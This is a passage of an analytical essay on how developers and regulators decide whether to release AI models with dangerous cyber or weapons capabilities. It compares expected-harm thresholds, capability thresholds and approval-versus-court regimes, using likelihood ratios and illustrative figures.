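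Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a further objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and no catastrophe followed its launch. It is plausible that the two models have similar abilities. On one simulated network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the model is safe. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing one in its first few weeks, a quiet launch would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its launch does not show what would have happened without them.

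### One company, two famous decisions

Both cases come from Anthropic, and both are well known because the company acted. Cautious decisions give only lower bounds on L, so a collection of them will tend to make developers look careful. Ordinary releases would give upper bounds, but only if developers published their probabilities, and many have not published the evidence needed to estimate them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that, of seven leading companies, only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial of how much its models help people.

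Anthropic also wrote its reasons to be published and had an interest in how they sounded. Withholding a model can advertise both its power and its maker's caution. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". If publicity makes up for some of the lost sales, a false alarm costs the company less, and its L is higher even if it cares no more about the public. But Anthropic also made the unflattering admission that, late in its testing, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

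### Limits on expected harm

Written thresholds should be easier to interpret than single decisions, because whoever writes them can state the base rate and the costs in advance. Anterola and colleagues try this for hacking. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm from each success. They then estimate how much harm a model would add through each kind of attack and sum the results.

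For example, they assume 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords through deceptive messages, with $10,000 of harm from each success. They suppose that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of those would succeed. The added harm is then

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to about $68 billion. Finally, they multiply by a figure for how much access attackers would have under each form of release:

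| Form of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $136 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $68 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.3 billion |
| Staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic risks. To bring the totals below that figure, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law concerns a single incident and their totals cover a whole year.

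Most of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses. They took an outside estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of harm a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divided it among the ten kinds of attack. Anywhere in that range, public access would add more than $1 billion of harm. But on the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated network attack would add about $50 billion, mostly through simple fraud. A $1 billion limit would therefore have ruled out public access to much weaker models too.

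The calculation also leaves out the benefits of release, including the model's value to defenders. Under the expected-cost rule, a limit of $1 billion is right only if restricting the model would mean losing about $1 billion of benefits. If filtered public access instead brought $50 billion a year more in benefits than access for vetted users, it would be the better choice, despite its $39 billion of added harm.

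Anterola and colleagues propose basing the trigger for stronger safeguards on a model's success rate on the simulated network attack, not on the dollar total. They would act when that rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With the type of interval they specify, a single success always meets this condition. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would therefore have an 18% chance of triggering stronger safeguards in 10 runs and an 87% chance in 100. They rightly want the number of runs fixed in advance.

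For biological weapons, they decline to set a number. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that no record exists for checking estimates of how often people attempt them or how likely they are to succeed.

### Limits on capability

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) responds to the same lack of data by relying mainly on what a model can do. It recommends estimating likelihoods where possible, but treats capability as a useful, if imperfect, substitute when those estimates are unreliable. A model would cross the paper's proposed limit for weapons of mass destruction if it were substantially more useful for planning or carrying out an attack than sources such as the internet and scientific literature.

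They then add a margin of safety. If expert-level ability would be intolerable, a developer might set the limit halfway to it, especially for a model that anyone can download. Some limits should also apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because attackers can often get around them. A small but detectable increase in risk would not cross the limit, though it should prompt closer study.

The margin can also cover errors in measurement. Raman and colleagues suggest two possible tests: whether the average increase in people's performance is below the limit, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. Opus 4 would have passed the first test but failed the second, because its average was 2.53, the limit was 2.8, and the upper end of the interval calculated above was 3.6. The second test is the Neyman–Pearson approach with the errors reversed, since it limits misses instead of false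 alarms. With a 95% interval, a model whose true increase is exactly at the limit has only about a 2.5% chance of passing it.

The two methods put the inputs to the rule in different places:

| Input | Limit on expected harm | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Number of attacks and their probability of success | Usually no figure, with a margin of safety instead |
| Cost of a miss | Harm from each successful attack | Choice of which outcomes are intolerable |
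| Cost of a false alarm | Left out, with a fixed dollar limit instead | Not weighed against intolerable risks |

A limit on expected harm is easier to correct than a limit on capability, because a critic can replace one number and recalculate. When nobody knows the numbers, a capability limit is easier to apply, but two people may agree on the same margin, one because they think attacks are common and moderately harmful, and the other because they think attacks are very rare and devastating.

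Neither method gives much weight to false alarms. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, which in effect makes L unlimited once a model's risk reaches that level. Below it, they want regulators to weigh risks against benefits, so it matters a great deal where that level is set.

### Approval before release or proof in court

A law must also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Two American proposals from 2026, neither of them enacted, do this in opposite ways. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked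 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found the draft too weak and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, on state laws.

If the evidence is inconclusive, a model that needs approval stays off the market, while a model that the government must challenge in court goes ahead. Suppose a regulator refuses approval whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, and a court blocks a model only when that probability is above 50%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from either proposal. They correspond to cost ratios of 99 and 1. The likelihood ratios needed to stop a release are then:

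| Base rate | To refuse approval | To persuade the court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Above 10 | Above 999 |
| 1 in 10 | Above 0.09 | Above 9 |

If 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, the regulator would refuse approval after one flag from the test in the running example, while the court would block the model only after three independent flags. If 1 model in 10 is dangerous, the regulator would refuse approval unless the developer's evidence favoured safety by at least 11 to 1, while the court would block the model only if the government's evidence favoured danger by more than 9 to 1.

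The word "imminent" makes the standard even harder to meet because it excludes slower dangers, such as a model that is very likely to help someone build a weapon over several years. A regulator could have refused to approve Opus 4 because the company had not ruled out the dangerous capability. But a court would have had little proof of an imminent catastrophe, since everyone in the planning trial made critical mistakes. The government would have had a stronger case against Mythos Preview, which had produced working attacks, but would still have had to show that a catastrophe would soon follow.

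Requiring approval delays every safe model. If the review adds little information, the delay may do more harm than the review prevents. Going to court delays only the models that the government challenges, but a dangerous model that remained in use could do harm before the judge rules.

The default also affects what evidence developers produce. If the government must prove danger, a developer who tests a model thoroughly may produce evidence that the government can use against it. If the developer must show safety, it has a reason to run tests, but also to choose tests that dangerous models pass almost as often as safe ones. A pass on such a test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a regulator who lets developers choose their own tests may approve a model on almost no evidence.
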